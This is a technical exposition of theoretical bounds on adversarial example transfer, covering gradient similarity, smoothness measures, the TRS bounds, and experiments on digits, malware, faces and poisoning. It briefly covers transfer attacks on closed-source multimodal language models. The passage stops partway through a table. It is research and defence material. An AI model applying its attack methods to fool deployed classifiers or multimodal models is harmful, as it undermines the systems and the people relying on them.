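# Theoretical bounds on adversarial transfer from gradient similarity and model smoothness

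## Transfer attacks, input gradients and smoothness

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The textbook case involves an image classifier, which takes in pixel values and returns a label. If an attacker adds a faint pattern of noise to a photograph of a dog, the classifier may label it "truck" while a person still sees a dog. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), traces the idea to theoretical work in 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an efficient method that works on neural networks. It computes how the model's output changes with each input value, then shifts the values in the direction that most increases the model's error.

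That recipe needs a white-box attack, in which the attacker has full access to the model. Outsiders rarely have that access, but they can build or download a different model, attack it, and hope that the resulting example also works on the model they care about. It often does, and this is called transfer. The model used to build the example is the source model (many papers call it the surrogate), and the model it is then used against is the target model. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses a strict version of this setting, in which the attacker sends the target no queries while building the example. Other attackers do query the target, to train a source that imitates it.

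Transfer matters to anyone who hopes secrecy will protect a model. It also matters for ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models into one prediction, because the extra members add little protection if whatever fools one also fools the rest. *TRS* (2021) proved upper and lower bounds on how often transfer happens, in terms of how similar the two models' gradients are and how smooth the models are. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), which concerns attacks on commercial models that read both images and text, cites the same two factors in its analysis of transfer.

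### What counts as a transfer

Let x be a clean input, y its correct label and δ the perturbation, so the adversarial example is x + δ. The attack radius ε caps the size of δ. In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants any wrong answer and so tries to make the correct label fit as badly as possible. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to make a particular wrong label fit well.

*TRS* counts an untargeted attack as transferring only when the source F and the target G both label x correctly and both label x + δ incorrectly, though their wrong labels may differ. For a targeted attack, both models must still label x correctly, but they must also both give x + δ the label that the attacker chose. The transfer probability is the chance that all four conditions hold for an input drawn at random from the data. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same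 definition.

The transfer probability is calculated over all images, not only those on which the attack fools the source. Suppose that both models are right on 900 of 1,000 images, that the attack fools the source on 855 of those, and that 513 of the 855 also fool the target. The transfer probability is 51.3%, whereas counting only the 855 successful attacks on the source would give 60%. A weak attack or poor accuracy on clean images therefore gives a low transfer probability, even between two identical models. The four conditions are symmetric, so swapping F and G changes nothing. The source's special role comes from a separate assumption that the attack succeeds against F with at least some stated probability.

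Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, measure the target's loss on the adversarial example rather than the probability of transfer. A rise in loss makes a mistake more likely but doesn't guarantee one, so getting from a result about loss to one about transfer probability takes a further step.

### The loss and its gradient

The loss ℓ(x, y) is a non-negative number that measures how badly a model's output for x fits the label y. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the model's confidence in y. A confidence of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.105, and 0.1 gives about 2.3. The model predicts the label with the smallest loss. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss on given inputs, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input.

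The input gradient, written ∇ℓ, is the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to each input value. It points in the direction in which the loss increases fastest, and its length is the slope in that direction. For a very small step δ, the loss changes by about δ · ∇ℓ, which is found by multiplying each component of the step by the matching component of the gradient and adding the results.

Gradient similarity, S, is the cosine of the angle between the two models' input gradients at the same input and label:

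S = (∇ℓ_F · ∇ℓ_G) / (‖∇ℓ_F‖ ‖∇ℓ_G‖)

Here ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. In a two-pixel image, for example, the target's gradient might be (3, 4), which has length 5, and the source's (2, 0), which has length 2. The dot product is 6, so S = 6/10 = 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 who follows the source's gradient takes the step (0.1, 0), which raises the target's loss by about 0.3. With white-box access to the target, the attacker would take the step (0.06, 0.08) and raise the loss by about 0.5. The transferred step achieves 0.6 of the white-box increase, which equals the cosine S.

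If the source's gradient were (4, −3), at right angles to the target's, S would be zero and the step would leave the target's loss roughly unchanged. If it were (−3, −4), the step would make the target more confident in the right answer. The length of the source's gradient doesn't matter, because the attacker always uses the whole budget.

The cosine varies between inputs. Experimenters usually average it over a sample, but *TRS* uses the smallest cosine over all inputs and labels in its lower bound and the largest in its upper bound. Zhang and colleagues also use the smallest cosine in their lower bound, but take it only over inputs from the data distribution.

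### Three meanings of "smooth"

The word "smooth" causes a good deal of trouble in this literature, because authors attach it to three different quantities.

One sense of smoothness is how slowly the loss changes as the input moves. If the loss never changes by more than B times the distance moved, B is a Lipschitz constant for the loss. For a differentiable loss, the smallest such B is the greatest length of the input gradient. Demontis and colleagues use this sense when they write that strongly regularised classifiers, whose training penalises complexity, have smaller input gradients and so "learn smoother functions".

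Another is the gradient's rate of change. A model is β-smooth if, for every pair of inputs x₁ and x₂ and every label y,

‖∇ℓ(x₁, y) − ∇ℓ(x₂, y)‖ ≤ β ‖x₁ − x₂‖

A small β means the slope varies little from place to place. When β = 0, the loss is linear, though it can still be steep.

Local curvature, σ, is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at an input x. It equals the second derivative along the direction in which the loss bends upward most sharply. Zhang and colleagues use σ because they can measure it on sampled data, while a β that must hold everywhere is hard to measure that way. The largest σ over the data never exceeds β and can be much smaller, because β must also cover inputs far from any data point.

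A function of one variable shows how the three measures differ. Let ℓ(x) = 1 + 0.001 sin(100x), a flat line with a tiny, rapid ripple. Its derivative is 0.1 cos(100x), so the gradient never exceeds 0.1. Its second derivative is −10 sin(100x), which ranges from −10 to 10, so β = 10. The second derivative is zero at x = 0, so measuring σ only there would suggest that the function is straight. By comparison, the ramp ℓ(x) = 10x for x between 0 and 1 has a gradient of 10 everywhere, a hundred times the ripple's maximum, but its β is zero. Which function is smoother depends on whether smoothness means a small gradient or a small β. The ramp is much easier to attack, because moving x from 0 to 0.1 raises the loss by 1, while no move on the ripple can change the loss by more than 0.002.

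The distinction matters in practice because the theorems in *TRS* rest mainly on β, but its training method penalises a different quantity. Since β is hard to penalise during training, the method penalises the length of the gradient in a neighbourhood of each input. The justification is that short gradients go with small weights, and small weights limit how sharply an ordinary network can bend. That may well hold for these networks, but the ripple shows that short gradients do not by themselves imply a small β.

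Both β and σ increase as a model becomes less smooth, so when Zimmer and Karame (2025) write in *Tuning for Two Adversaries* that a model's smoothness decreases, they mean that σ increases.

### Two inequalities

The proofs lean on two standard facts. The first is the second-order Taylor inequality, which limits how far a loss can stray from its straight-line prediction. If the loss is β-smooth, then for any step δ

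|ℓ(x + δ, y) − ℓ(x, y) − δ · ∇ℓ(x, y)| ≤ β‖δ‖²/2

This is because, a fraction t of the way along the step, the gradient differs from its starting value by at most βt‖δ‖. Multiplying this bound by the step length ‖δ‖ and integrating over t from 0 to 1 gives β‖δ‖²/2.

In the two-pixel example, suppose the target has β = 10. The transferred step of length 0.1 had a predicted rise of 0.3. The margin of error is 10 × 0.01/2 = 0.05, so the true rise lies between 0.25 and 0.35. If the step is ten times longer, the prediction grows tenfold, to 3, but the margin grows a hundredfold, to 5. The loss could then rise by as much as 8 or fall by as much as 2, so the gradient at the starting point no longer determines whether it rises or falls. When the two gradients are at right angles, the prediction is zero, but the loss can still rise by as much as the margin, so dissimilar gradients alone cannot rule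 out transfer.

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* makes the same kind of assumption about the target model, but only along the path of the attacker's steps. This is much more plausible than assuming a limit that holds at every possible input.

Taylor's inequality concerns one input at a time, and a transfer probability concerns the whole distribution of inputs. Markov's inequality makes the connection. If a quantity X is never negative and a is any positive number, then

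Pr(X ≥ a) ≤ E[X]/a

where E[X] is the average of X. If more than a tenth of a town's households owned ten cars each, the town's average would have to exceed one car per household, and the inequality is no deeper than that.

Markov's inequality can turn an average loss into a bound on the error rate. A model that gives more than half its confidence to the correct label gets the answer right, so every mistake involves confidence of one half or less in that label, and hence a cross-entropy loss of at least 0.693. If the expected loss ξ, the average on clean data (which *TRS* calls the empirical risk), is 0.1, the error rate is at most 0.1/0.693, or about 14%. The real error rate might be 3%, but the inequality uses only the average loss, so the bound has to hold for the worst distribution with that average. With an expected loss of 0.8, the bound is 115%, which is vacuous because no error rate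 can exceed 100%.

Some quantities in the proofs can be negative. For example, the dot product of a step with a unit-length gradient can be anywhere from −ε to ε. Adding ε makes it nonnegative, so Markov's inequality applies, but the resulting bound is looser.

### From pixel budgets to Euclidean length

The theorems in *TRS* measure δ by its Euclidean length. The paper's experiments, like most in the field, mostly limit the change to each pixel value separately, and the two scales are easy to confuse.

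Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. With values scaled from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.02 per value allows a change of about five brightness levels out of 255. If every value moves by the full 0.02, the Euclidean length of the perturbation is 0.02 × √3,072, or about 1.1. The fast gradient sign method, the simplest gradient attack, does move every value by the full allowance, up or down according to the sign of the gradient.

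| Images | Limit per value | Greatest Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (3,072 values) | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 1.7 |
| MNIST handwritten digits (784 values) | 0.3 | 8.4 |

A theorem for Euclidean radius 1.1 therefore covers every attack on CIFAR-10 that changes each value by at most 0.02. However, the Taylor margin depends on the square of the perturbation's length, so at a length of 1.1 it is about 0.6β. Using 0.02 as the length would give 0.0002β, which is too small by a factor of 3,072.

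### Does smoothing reduce transfer or increase it?

The Taylor inequality doesn't determine whether smoothness helps the attacker or the defender. In the two-pixel example, the target's loss was sure to rise by between 0.25 and 0.35. If the target's β falls from 10 to 2 and the gradients stay the same, the range narrows to between 0.29 and 0.31. This lowers the largest rise the inequality allows, which helps the defender, but it also raises the guaranteed rise, which helps the attacker. Smoothness makes the outcome depend more closely on the angle between the gradients, so which side benefits depends on that angle.

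Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions about smoothness. *TRS* concludes that smooth models with dissimilar gradients share few adversarial examples, and recommends training the members of an ensemble to have both properties. Zhang and colleagues study the attacker's side and argue that a smoother source produces examples that transfer better, although some ways of smoothing a model also make its gradients less aligned with the target's. Demontis and colleagues likewise find that simpler models tend to be better sources, and that targets with small gradients are harder to fool. Zimmer and Karame advise defenders worried about transfer attacks to make the target less smooth, although this weakens protection against attackers who can query it.

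Some evidence doesn't clearly fit either lesson. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by how well they withstood a strong white-box attack, then used one model drawn at random from each tenth of the ranking as a source. Across the transfer attacks, the correlation between a source's robustness and its success fell between −0.5 and 0.5, which the paper interprets as no relationship. Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and robustness is only a rough proxy for smoothness. Still, if smoother sources were reliably better, these results might have shown some sign of it. It remains unclear whether someone protecting a model should train it to be smoother or less smooth.

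## The view that gradient alignment and the target's gradient size decide transfer

The simplest theory of transfer treats each model's loss as linear over the small distance the attacker can move. In the formula Demontis and colleagues derived for two-class problems, how much a transferred step raises the target's loss depends on the size of the target's gradient and the angle between the two models' gradients. The source model affects the result only through that angle.

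### From the source's gradient to the target's loss

An attacker who cannot see the target G looks for the perturbation δ, of length at most ε, that most increases the loss of the source F. Under the straight-line approximation,

ℓ_F(x + δ) ≈ ℓ_F(x) + δ · ∇ℓ_F(x)

The attacker controls only the dot product. A dot product equals the lengths of the two vectors multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them, so it is largest when δ uses the whole budget and points along the gradient:

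δ* = ε ∇ℓ_F(x) / ‖∇ℓ_F(x)‖

The same approximation, applied to the target's loss, gives the effect of this step on the target:

ℓ_G(x + δ*) − ℓ_G(x) ≈ δ* · ∇ℓ_G(x) = ε ‖∇ℓ_G(x)‖ cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the two gradients, so cos θ is the gradient similarity S. An attacker with white-box access to the target would follow the target's own gradient, which makes the cosine 1 and increases the loss by ε‖∇ℓ_G‖. This is the largest increase that any step of length ε can achieve while the approximation holds. A transferred step achieves a fraction cos θ of this maximum, as in the earlier two-pixel example.

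The cosine between two models' gradients is the same in both directions, but the gradients can differ in size, so attacks can transfer better in one direction than the other. In that example, the step made on the source raised the target's loss by 0.3, while a step of the same length made on the target would raise the source's loss by only 0.12. *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (Adam, Smirnov and colleagues, 2019) attributed such differences between models of the same architecture to the sizes of their gradients.

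The cosine is exactly the right fraction only when the limit on δ is Euclidean. If the limit applies to each pixel separately, the fast gradient sign method gives the best step on the source. The fraction achieved is then the share of pixels where the two gradients agree in sign, minus the share where they disagree, with each pixel weighted by the size of the target's gradient there. This can differ from the cosine. For example, if the source's gradient is (4, −3) and the target's is (3, 4), the cosine is zero, but the sign step (0.1, −0.1) changes the target's loss by 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, making the target slightly more confident in the correct answer.

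### Gradient size, alignment and variability

Demontis and colleagues turned this analysis into three measures, each averaged over many clean inputs. One is gradient size, the length of the target's input gradient, which does not depend on the attacker's choice of source model. Heavier regularisation usually makes it smaller. They warn against comparing gradient sizes across different learning algorithms. On the digit task, for example, their weakly regularised logistic classifier had the largest gradients of any model but was not the easiest to fool.

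Gradient alignment is the cosine of the angle between the source's and target's input gradients. Because it compares two models, it can rank very different kinds of source models against the same target. Computing it takes only one gradient from each model and no attack. But an attacker without access to the target cannot compute it and has to guess which sources are likely to align well.

Loss variability concerns the source. Suppose that the attacker trains the source many times, each time on a fresh sample of the same kind of data, and records its loss at one fixed input. The variability is the variance of those losses:

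V = E[ℓ_F²] − (E[ℓ_F])²

where the average E runs over training sets. If V is large, the peaks in the source's loss owe a lot to the particular training sample. An attack that climbs one of those peaks may find nothing similar in a target that learned from other data. This measure does not come out of the formula above. It is a separate argument about whether the two losses peak in the same places, and it concerns what changes when the source is retrained, not how sharply one trained model's loss bends.

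### Tests on digits, malware and faces

The main experiment used images of handwritten eights and nines from MNIST. In each of ten repetitions, Demontis and colleagues trained the target on 5,900 images and the source on 5,900 different ones, then attacked 1,000 test images. The attacker never queried the target. The models were linear support vector machines (SVMs), SVMs with an RBF kernel (which allows a curved boundary), logistic and ridge classifiers, and neural networks with two hidden layers of 50 units. Each had a high-complexity version with weak regularisation and a low-complexity version with strong regularisation. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, served only as targets because they have no gradient.

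The attack increased the source model's loss in repeated steps, typically about a hundred, within a Euclidean radius of up to 5. For each model, the table gives its error rate under white-box attack and the average error rate of all twelve targets on adversarial examples made on that model.

| Learning algorithm | White-box error at ε = 1, high / low complexity | Mean error caused as a source at ε = 2, high / low complexity |
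|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 96% / 19% | 22% / 69% |
| Logistic | 89% / 60% | 31% / 51% |
| Ridge | 100% / 83% | 21% / 43% |
| RBF SVM | 17% / 10% | 57% / 68% |
| Neural network | 31% / 21% | 56% / 66% |

Within every algorithm, the simpler model was harder to attack and produced attacks that transferred better. At ε = 1, both differences had p-values below 0.01 for all five algorithms, which with ten comparisons requires all ten to point the same way. Even with a fifth of the source data, an attacker using a low-complexity SVM caused a mean error of 64% at ε = 2, compared with 69% with all of it.

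Alignment helps to explain why simple sources did well. The gradients of two high-complexity linear SVMs trained on separate data had an average cosine similarity of 0.14, compared with 0.32 for a low-complexity SVM and the same high-complexity target. At ε = 1, examples from the low-complexity source produced a 28% error rate, against 9% for the high-complexity source and 96% for the white-box attack. The two transfer rates are 0.29 and 0.09 of the white-box rate, not far from the cosines of 0.32 and 0.14.

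The match disappears as the radius grows. For the same two sources, the errors rose to 80% and 27% at ε = 2, and to 100% and 83% at ε = 5. The cosine gives the fraction of the white-box increase in loss that transfers, not the fraction of images fooled. When the white-box increase is many times what an error requires, even a seventh of it is enough to fool most images.

A second experiment tested Android malware detection on the DREBIN collection of apps. Each app was represented by 5,000 yes-or-no features, and the attacker could add up to 30 features to a malicious app but not remove any. The pattern was similar. With five features added, white-box attacks got 98% of malicious apps past the high-complexity linear SVM and 27% past the low-complexity one. With 30 features added, transfer attacks crafted on the high-complexity model had an average evasion rate of 43%, compared with 62% for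 those crafted on the low-complexity model.

The experiments on faces from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) tested a different attack, poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with training examples so that the resulting model makes more errors on ordinary data. The derivation carries over if the loss is the target's loss on clean held-out data and the gradient is taken with respect to the poisoned example. Demontis and colleagues also ran this attack on MNIST. The following table gives the Pearson correlation between gradient alignment and two outcomes: how closely the transferred perturbation resembled the white-box one, and the ratio of the transferred error to the white-box error.

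| Attack and data | Alignment and similarity of perturbations | Alignment and error ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Altered test inputs, MNIST | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Altered test inputs, DREBIN | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Poisoned training data, MNIST | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Poisoned training data, LFW | 0.45 | 0.31 |

For altered inputs, these results are good support for the theory, with some reservations. The hundred pairs of models on each dataset come from only ten kinds of model, so they are not independent, and the p-values (below 10⁻¹⁰) make the result look more certain than it is. Also, three of the five algorithms are linear, which is the most favorable case for a first-order theory. The attack used the loss −y·f(x), where f(x) is the model's score and y is +1 or −1. For a linear classifier, this loss is a straight-line function of the input, so the first-order approximation has no error, apart from the effect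 of keeping pixels between 0 and 1.

The poisoning experiments give this view much weaker support. On MNIST, the best sources were usually those whose regularisation matched the target's, and for SVMs a more variable source was better. On the faces, high- and low-complexity sources did not differ significantly. Some results exceeded the supposed ceiling. When the attacker poisoned 20% of the face data, poison made against a low-complexity logistic classifier raised a low-complexity SVM's error to 41%, while poison made against that SVM itself raised it to only 30%. The ceiling applies to the linear approximation. An actual white-box attack can get stuck at a low local maximum of the target's loss, and a smoother source may lead the attacker to a higher one.

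Random forests are also an exception. A forest has no useful input gradient, so the cosine between its gradient and the source's is undefined. Yet at ε = 1, attacks from nearly every source raised the forests' error on MNIST to around 50%, far above that of most other targets. One tree classified an image as an eight if a certain pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack moved that pixel from 0 to 0.028. On DREBIN, where the attacker changed only a few features, forests were among the hardest targets.

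### Transfer between nearly perpendicular gradients

*Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) tested the effect of alignment by training eight pairs of models to have parallel gradients and eight pairs to have perpendicular ones. All were LeNets, which are small convolutional networks, trained on MNIST. The median transfer rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular pairs. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the two groups shared an architecture and a dataset and differed in the gradient angle they were trained to have.

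Models that were not trained to have aligned gradients often have nearly perpendicular ones, yet adversarial examples still transfer between them. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found gradient cosines near zero between all the different image classifiers it compared, although untargeted examples transferred. It explained this partly by showing that the models' decision boundaries, the surfaces where the predicted label changes, lined up well. Demontis and colleagues cite this paper as empirical support for the cosine's role in transfer, which is hard to reconcile with the near-zero cosines it measured.

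Ten years later, *FlyHack* (2026) compared 50 models of the fly's visual system with six ordinary convolutional networks. At a fixed perturbation limit, 61% of attacks transferred between fly models, whose average cosine was 0.14. Between convolutional networks of the same size, 50% transferred, although the average cosine was −0.08.

A small positive cosine can be enough for transfer. Two random directions in a CIFAR-10 image typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.1 is well above chance, and a large gradient or radius can turn that alignment into an error, as happened with the SVMs. Transfer is harder to explain when the average cosine is zero or negative. Many individual inputs may still have positive cosines, but the gradient at the clean input may also be a poor guide to where the attack ends up.

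Researchers still use the average cosine as a standard measure. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) starts from it but warns that it can mislead for models trained to resist attack. In such models, many pixels have gradients close to zero, and a cosine over the full gradient treats them all as active. The cosine is still correct for a single Euclidean step, but the objection is stronger for per-pixel attacks, which move a pixel by the full allowance however small its gradient is.

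### Adding the curvature

The first-order formula has no error term, so on its own it can't guarantee anything. The Taylor inequality supplies one. If the target's loss is β_G-smooth and the attacker takes the single step δ* along the source's gradient, then

ε‖∇ℓ_G‖ cos θ − β_G ε²/2 ≤ ℓ_G(x + δ*) − ℓ_G(x) ≤ ε‖∇ℓ_G‖ cos θ + β_G ε²/2

The smoothness condition only has to hold along the line from x to x + δ*, and the loss does not have to be convex. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026), a paper on privacy in language models, proves the same inequality for a change in a model's weights instead of its input.

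The inequality includes only the target's smoothness because the source only sets the direction of the step, and the curvature of the source's loss away from x doesn't change that step. The source's smoothness also matters under the strict definition, which requires a transfer to fool both models. The same inequality then applies to the source with a cosine of 1, so its loss rises by ε‖∇ℓ_F‖, with an error of at most β_F ε²/2.

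An example with invented numbers shows what we can conclude from the inequality. Suppose the loss is −y·f(x), which is negative for a correct answer and positive for an error. Suppose also that the target's loss on the clean input is −0.55, the radius is 0.5, the target's gradient size is 2 and β_G is 0.5. The first-order change is then 0.5 × 2 × cos θ = cos θ, and the curvature margin is 0.5 × 0.25/2 = 0.0625.

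| Cosine | Target's loss after the step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | between 0.0875 and 0.2125 | certain error |
| 0.5 | between −0.1125 and 0.0125 | undecided |
| 0.4 | between −0.2125 and −0.0875 | certainly still correct |

The step is certain to fool the target if the cosine is above 0.6125 and certain to fail if it is below 0.4875. Between these values the outcome is uncertain. The width of this range is β_G ε/‖∇ℓ_G‖, which is 0.125 here. With β_G = 0, the range would shrink to a single threshold at 0.55. With β_G = 2, it would extend from 0.3 to 0.8, and the outcome would be uncertain at all three cosines. A smoother target therefore helps the attacker at a cosine of 0.7, by making success certain, and helps the defender at 0.4, by making failure certain.

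The thresholds depend on the target's gradient size. If it were 4 instead of 2, a cosine above about 0.31 would guarantee an error, so the attack with a cosine of 0.4 would be certain to succeed instead of certain to fail. This is the formal basis for Demontis and colleagues' advice that defenders prefer simpler, strongly regularised models, as long as they remain accurate enough.

### A recent theorem of the same form

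In October 2026, *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* gave a one-step theorem with the same structure. The attacker wants an altered image to resemble a second, chosen image in the target model's internal representation. Let J measure that resemblance, so a larger J is better for the attacker. The theorem compares two directions, d₁ and d₀, computed on the source model from the same starting point.

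Suppose that neither direction is longer than D, that J is L-smooth along both steps, and that the dot product of d₁ with the gradient of J exceeds that of d₀ by at least m. After one step of size α from the current image z,

J(z + αd₁) − J(z + αd₀) ≥ αm − Lα²D²

The proof applies the Taylor inequality twice. Each step's true effect lies within Lα²D²/2 of its linear prediction, and in the worst case both errors count against d₁. The right-hand side is positive whenever α is smaller than m/(LD²). As before, the source's smoothness does not appear in the bound.

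The advantage m comes from how the two directions pair K parts of the altered image with K parts of the chosen one. The direction d₀ weights all pairs equally, so wrong pairs receive 1 − 1/K of the weight. The direction d₁ uses optimal transport, which scores each pair and finds the overall matching with the lowest total score. An added term of strength h spreads the weights out. If every right pair scores at least Δ lower than the wrong ones on the source, wrong pairs receive at most h ln K/Δ of the weight.

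The theorem then assumes that raising the similarity of a right pair on the source also raises J on the target, at a rate A, and that doing so for a wrong pair lowers J at a rate B, with an error of at most ξ in either rate. If λ is the weight of this matching in the whole direction, then

m = λ[(A + B)(1 − 1/K − h ln K/Δ) − 2ξ]

and the theorem applies when m is positive.

These conditions are demanding. With the paper's experimental values of K = 10 and h = 0.1, Δ, the gap in cosine similarity between right and wrong pairs, must exceed about 0.26 even if ξ is zero. The assumption about A and B is itself a form of gradient alignment, and nobody can check it on a closed commercial model. The theorem shows what follows if source and target agree in this way, but it gives no reason to expect that they do.

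It also covers one ordinary gradient step, whereas the experiments used 300 steps that kept only the sign of each gradient component. According to the paper's appendix, using only the signs adds an error that can be proportional to α. Since the benefit is also proportional to α, smaller steps do not make the error negligible.

### Why the argument weakens over many steps

Most practical attacks recompute the source's gradient after every step, so the final perturbation no longer points along the source's gradient at the clean input. The cosine between the source's and target's gradients at that input may therefore not describe how well the perturbation aligns with the target's gradient.

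The Taylor inequality still holds for each step separately. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) uses it in this way, adding up the steps to limit how far a multi-step attack can raise a loss. For a transferred attack with steps s₀, s₁ and so on, taken from the points x₀, x₁ and so on, the target's total change in loss is

Σ s_t · ∇ℓ_G(x_t), give or take (β_G/2) Σ ‖s_t‖²

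Splitting the attacker's step into smaller ones shrinks the curvature term. Ten equal steps in a straight line cover the same distance as one large step, but with a tenth of the total error, so in the invented example the margin would fall from 0.0625 to 0.00625. However, the formula then requires the target's gradient, and its angle to the attacker's step, at ten points instead of one, and alignment at the clean input determines only the first term of the sum.

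The source's smoothness does matter here, because its gradient may change by as much as β_F r once the attacker has moved a distance r. If that change is less than the gradient's original length, the gradient can have turned by at most the angle whose sine is β_F r/‖∇ℓ_F‖. With β_F = 0.5, a gradient size of 2 and r = 0.5, that angle is about 7 degrees, and the clean-input cosine remains a fair guide. If β_F r exceeds the gradient's original length, the gradient could point in any direction without violating the inequality.

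In large networks the gradient turns quickly. *The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) compared gradients on ImageNet photographs before and after adding random noise of at most 1/255 per pixel value, which is half the size of one step in the paper's attack. For ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the average cosine between the two gradients was 0.64, or an angle of about 50 degrees. For Swin-B, another standard network, it was 0.36. For three models trained to resist attack, it was between 0.98 and 1.00, so the first-order approximation should hold over a longer distance for them.

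They also tested whether alignment could explain which images changed from success to failure, or the reverse, when a ten-step attack randomly resized the image at each step. The resulting change in alignment at the clean input was not significantly associated with the outcome for any of eight source–target pairs, but alignment averaged along the attacker's path was for all eight. Even so, the median correlation for the path average was only 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation between images.

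*Batch-in-Batch* (2024) offers a simpler check on whether a loss is close to linear. If the loss were linear, one-step and multi-step attacks would succeed about equally often, because the first gradient would already point to the best perturbation. For two models given standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the multi-step attack came to succeed much more often than the one-step attack as training went on. These were white-box attacks, but they show that a loss can be considerably nonlinear within the radius attackers use, even in models trained to withstand them.

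The extra steps can keep improving the attack on the source while helping less and less, or not at all, on the target. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Neighbourhood Gradient Information* (2024) found that gradients from near the clean image transfer better than those from later in the attack, when the perturbation increasingly fits features specific to the source. The theorems in *TRS* don't depend on the steps taken, because they cover any perturbation within the radius that fools the source often enough.

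## The view that smooth models with dissimilar gradients share few adversarial examples

*TRS* argues that perpendicular gradients keep transfer between two models low only if the models are also smooth, and its two bounds on the transfer probability are meant to support this claim. The one-step formula predicts no transfer whenever the gradients are perpendicular, but the paper opens with a picture of a counterexample. In it, two decision boundaries run at right angles almost everywhere, yet lie so close together that a perturbation that crosses one will usually cross the other.

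### Perpendicular boundaries that lie close together

For an exact example, suppose that inputs have two features, x₁ and x₂, and let z(x₁) be a triangular wave that runs between −0.01 and 0.01 with slopes of 1 and −1. The source labels an input positive if it lies above the curve z, and the target labels it positive if it lies above −z, so one boundary rises wherever the other falls. For a negative input, let the losses be x₂ − z(x₁) on the source and x₂ + z(x₁) on the target. The gradients are then (−1, 1) and (1, 1), or the reverse, and their dot product is zero everywhere except at the corners.

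Moving an input at x₂ = −0.1 a distance of 0.2 along the source's gradient raises x₂ by about 0.14, which puts the input above both boundaries. The first-order formula predicted no change in the target's loss, but the loss rises by 0.12 to 0.16. The formula fails because the target's gradient turns 90 degrees at every corner, and the step passes about seven corners.

A model whose gradient jumps has no finite β. Rounding off the corners makes β finite, but β must be about 100 or more because the gradient changes by 2 over a distance of 0.02. Rounding also makes both boundaries briefly horizontal at the tip of each tooth, so the two gradients coincide there and their cosine is 1, although the average cosine may still be close to zero. The upper bound in *TRS* uses the highest cosine over all inputs, so perpendicular gradients elsewhere would not lower it.

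Something similar seems to happen in trained networks. *TRS* plotted the decision regions of GAL, an earlier ensemble method that penalises only the cosine between gradients, and found very jagged boundaries. The same researchers trained an ensemble only for perpendicular gradients, and it classified no images correctly under a 50-step white-box attack on either MNIST or CIFAR-10.

### A lower bound for targeted attacks

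Let t be the wrong label that the attacker wants both models to output. The attack has to lower the loss for t, so a useful perturbation points against the gradient ∇ℓ(x, t). Let u_F and u_G be the source's and target's gradients for t, scaled to length 1. Then δ · u_F is how far the perturbation moves the input up the source's gradient. It lies between −ε and ε, and the attacker wants it to be negative.

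If both models are β-smooth, the theorem gives

Pr(transfer) ≥ (1 − α) − (η_F + η_G) − [ε(1 + α) + c_F(1 − α)] / (ε + c_G) − [ε(1 − α) / (ε + c_G)] √(2 − 2S_min)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α | The highest chance that the attack fails on the source |
| η_F, η_G | The two models' error rates on clean inputs |
| S_min | The lowest gradient similarity over all inputs and labels |
| c_F | A threshold for the source: if δ · u_F is above it, the attack on the source must fail |
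| c_G | A threshold for the target: if δ · u_G is at or below it, the attack on the target must succeed |

To define the thresholds, let m_F(x) be the smallest loss that the source assigns, on the adversarial example, to any label other than t. The source outputs t if its loss for t ends up below m_F(x). With m_G(x) as the matching quantity for the target,

c_F = the maximum over x of [m_F(x) − ℓ_F(x, t) + βε²/2] / ‖∇ℓ_F(x, t)‖

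c_G = the minimum over x of [m_G(x) − ℓ_G(x, t) − βε²/2] / ‖∇ℓ_G(x, t)‖

The difference m − ℓ is the change in loss that the attack must cause. Dividing it by the slope gives a distance along the gradient, and the β term accounts for curvature. For any input, if c_F is −0.45, a perturbation that moves less than 0.45 down the source's gradient fails on the source, and if c_G is −0.1, a perturbation that moves at least 0.1 down the target's gradient succeeds on the target.

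These definitions differ from the printed ones only in excluding t from the minimum in m. *TRS* takes that minimum over all labels, which, read literally, makes the bound useless. The target's loss for t can never be below its smallest loss over all labels, so by the Taylor inequality δ · u_G is never below c_G. The proof then relies on an upper bound for the probability of an event that practically always occurs, and the resulting lower bound is at most −(α + η_F + η_G). This looks like a slip, since the paper's untargeted theorem does exclude the label in question. Excluding t here repairs the theorem, and the proof needs no changes.

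To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, let ε = 0.5, α = 0.02, both error rates be 1%, c_F = −0.45 and c_G = 0. In the last column, β is higher by 1.6 and every gradient has length 2, which raises c_F to −0.35 and lowers c_G to −0.1.

| Lowest similarity | Lower bound | Lower bound with β higher by 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 54% |
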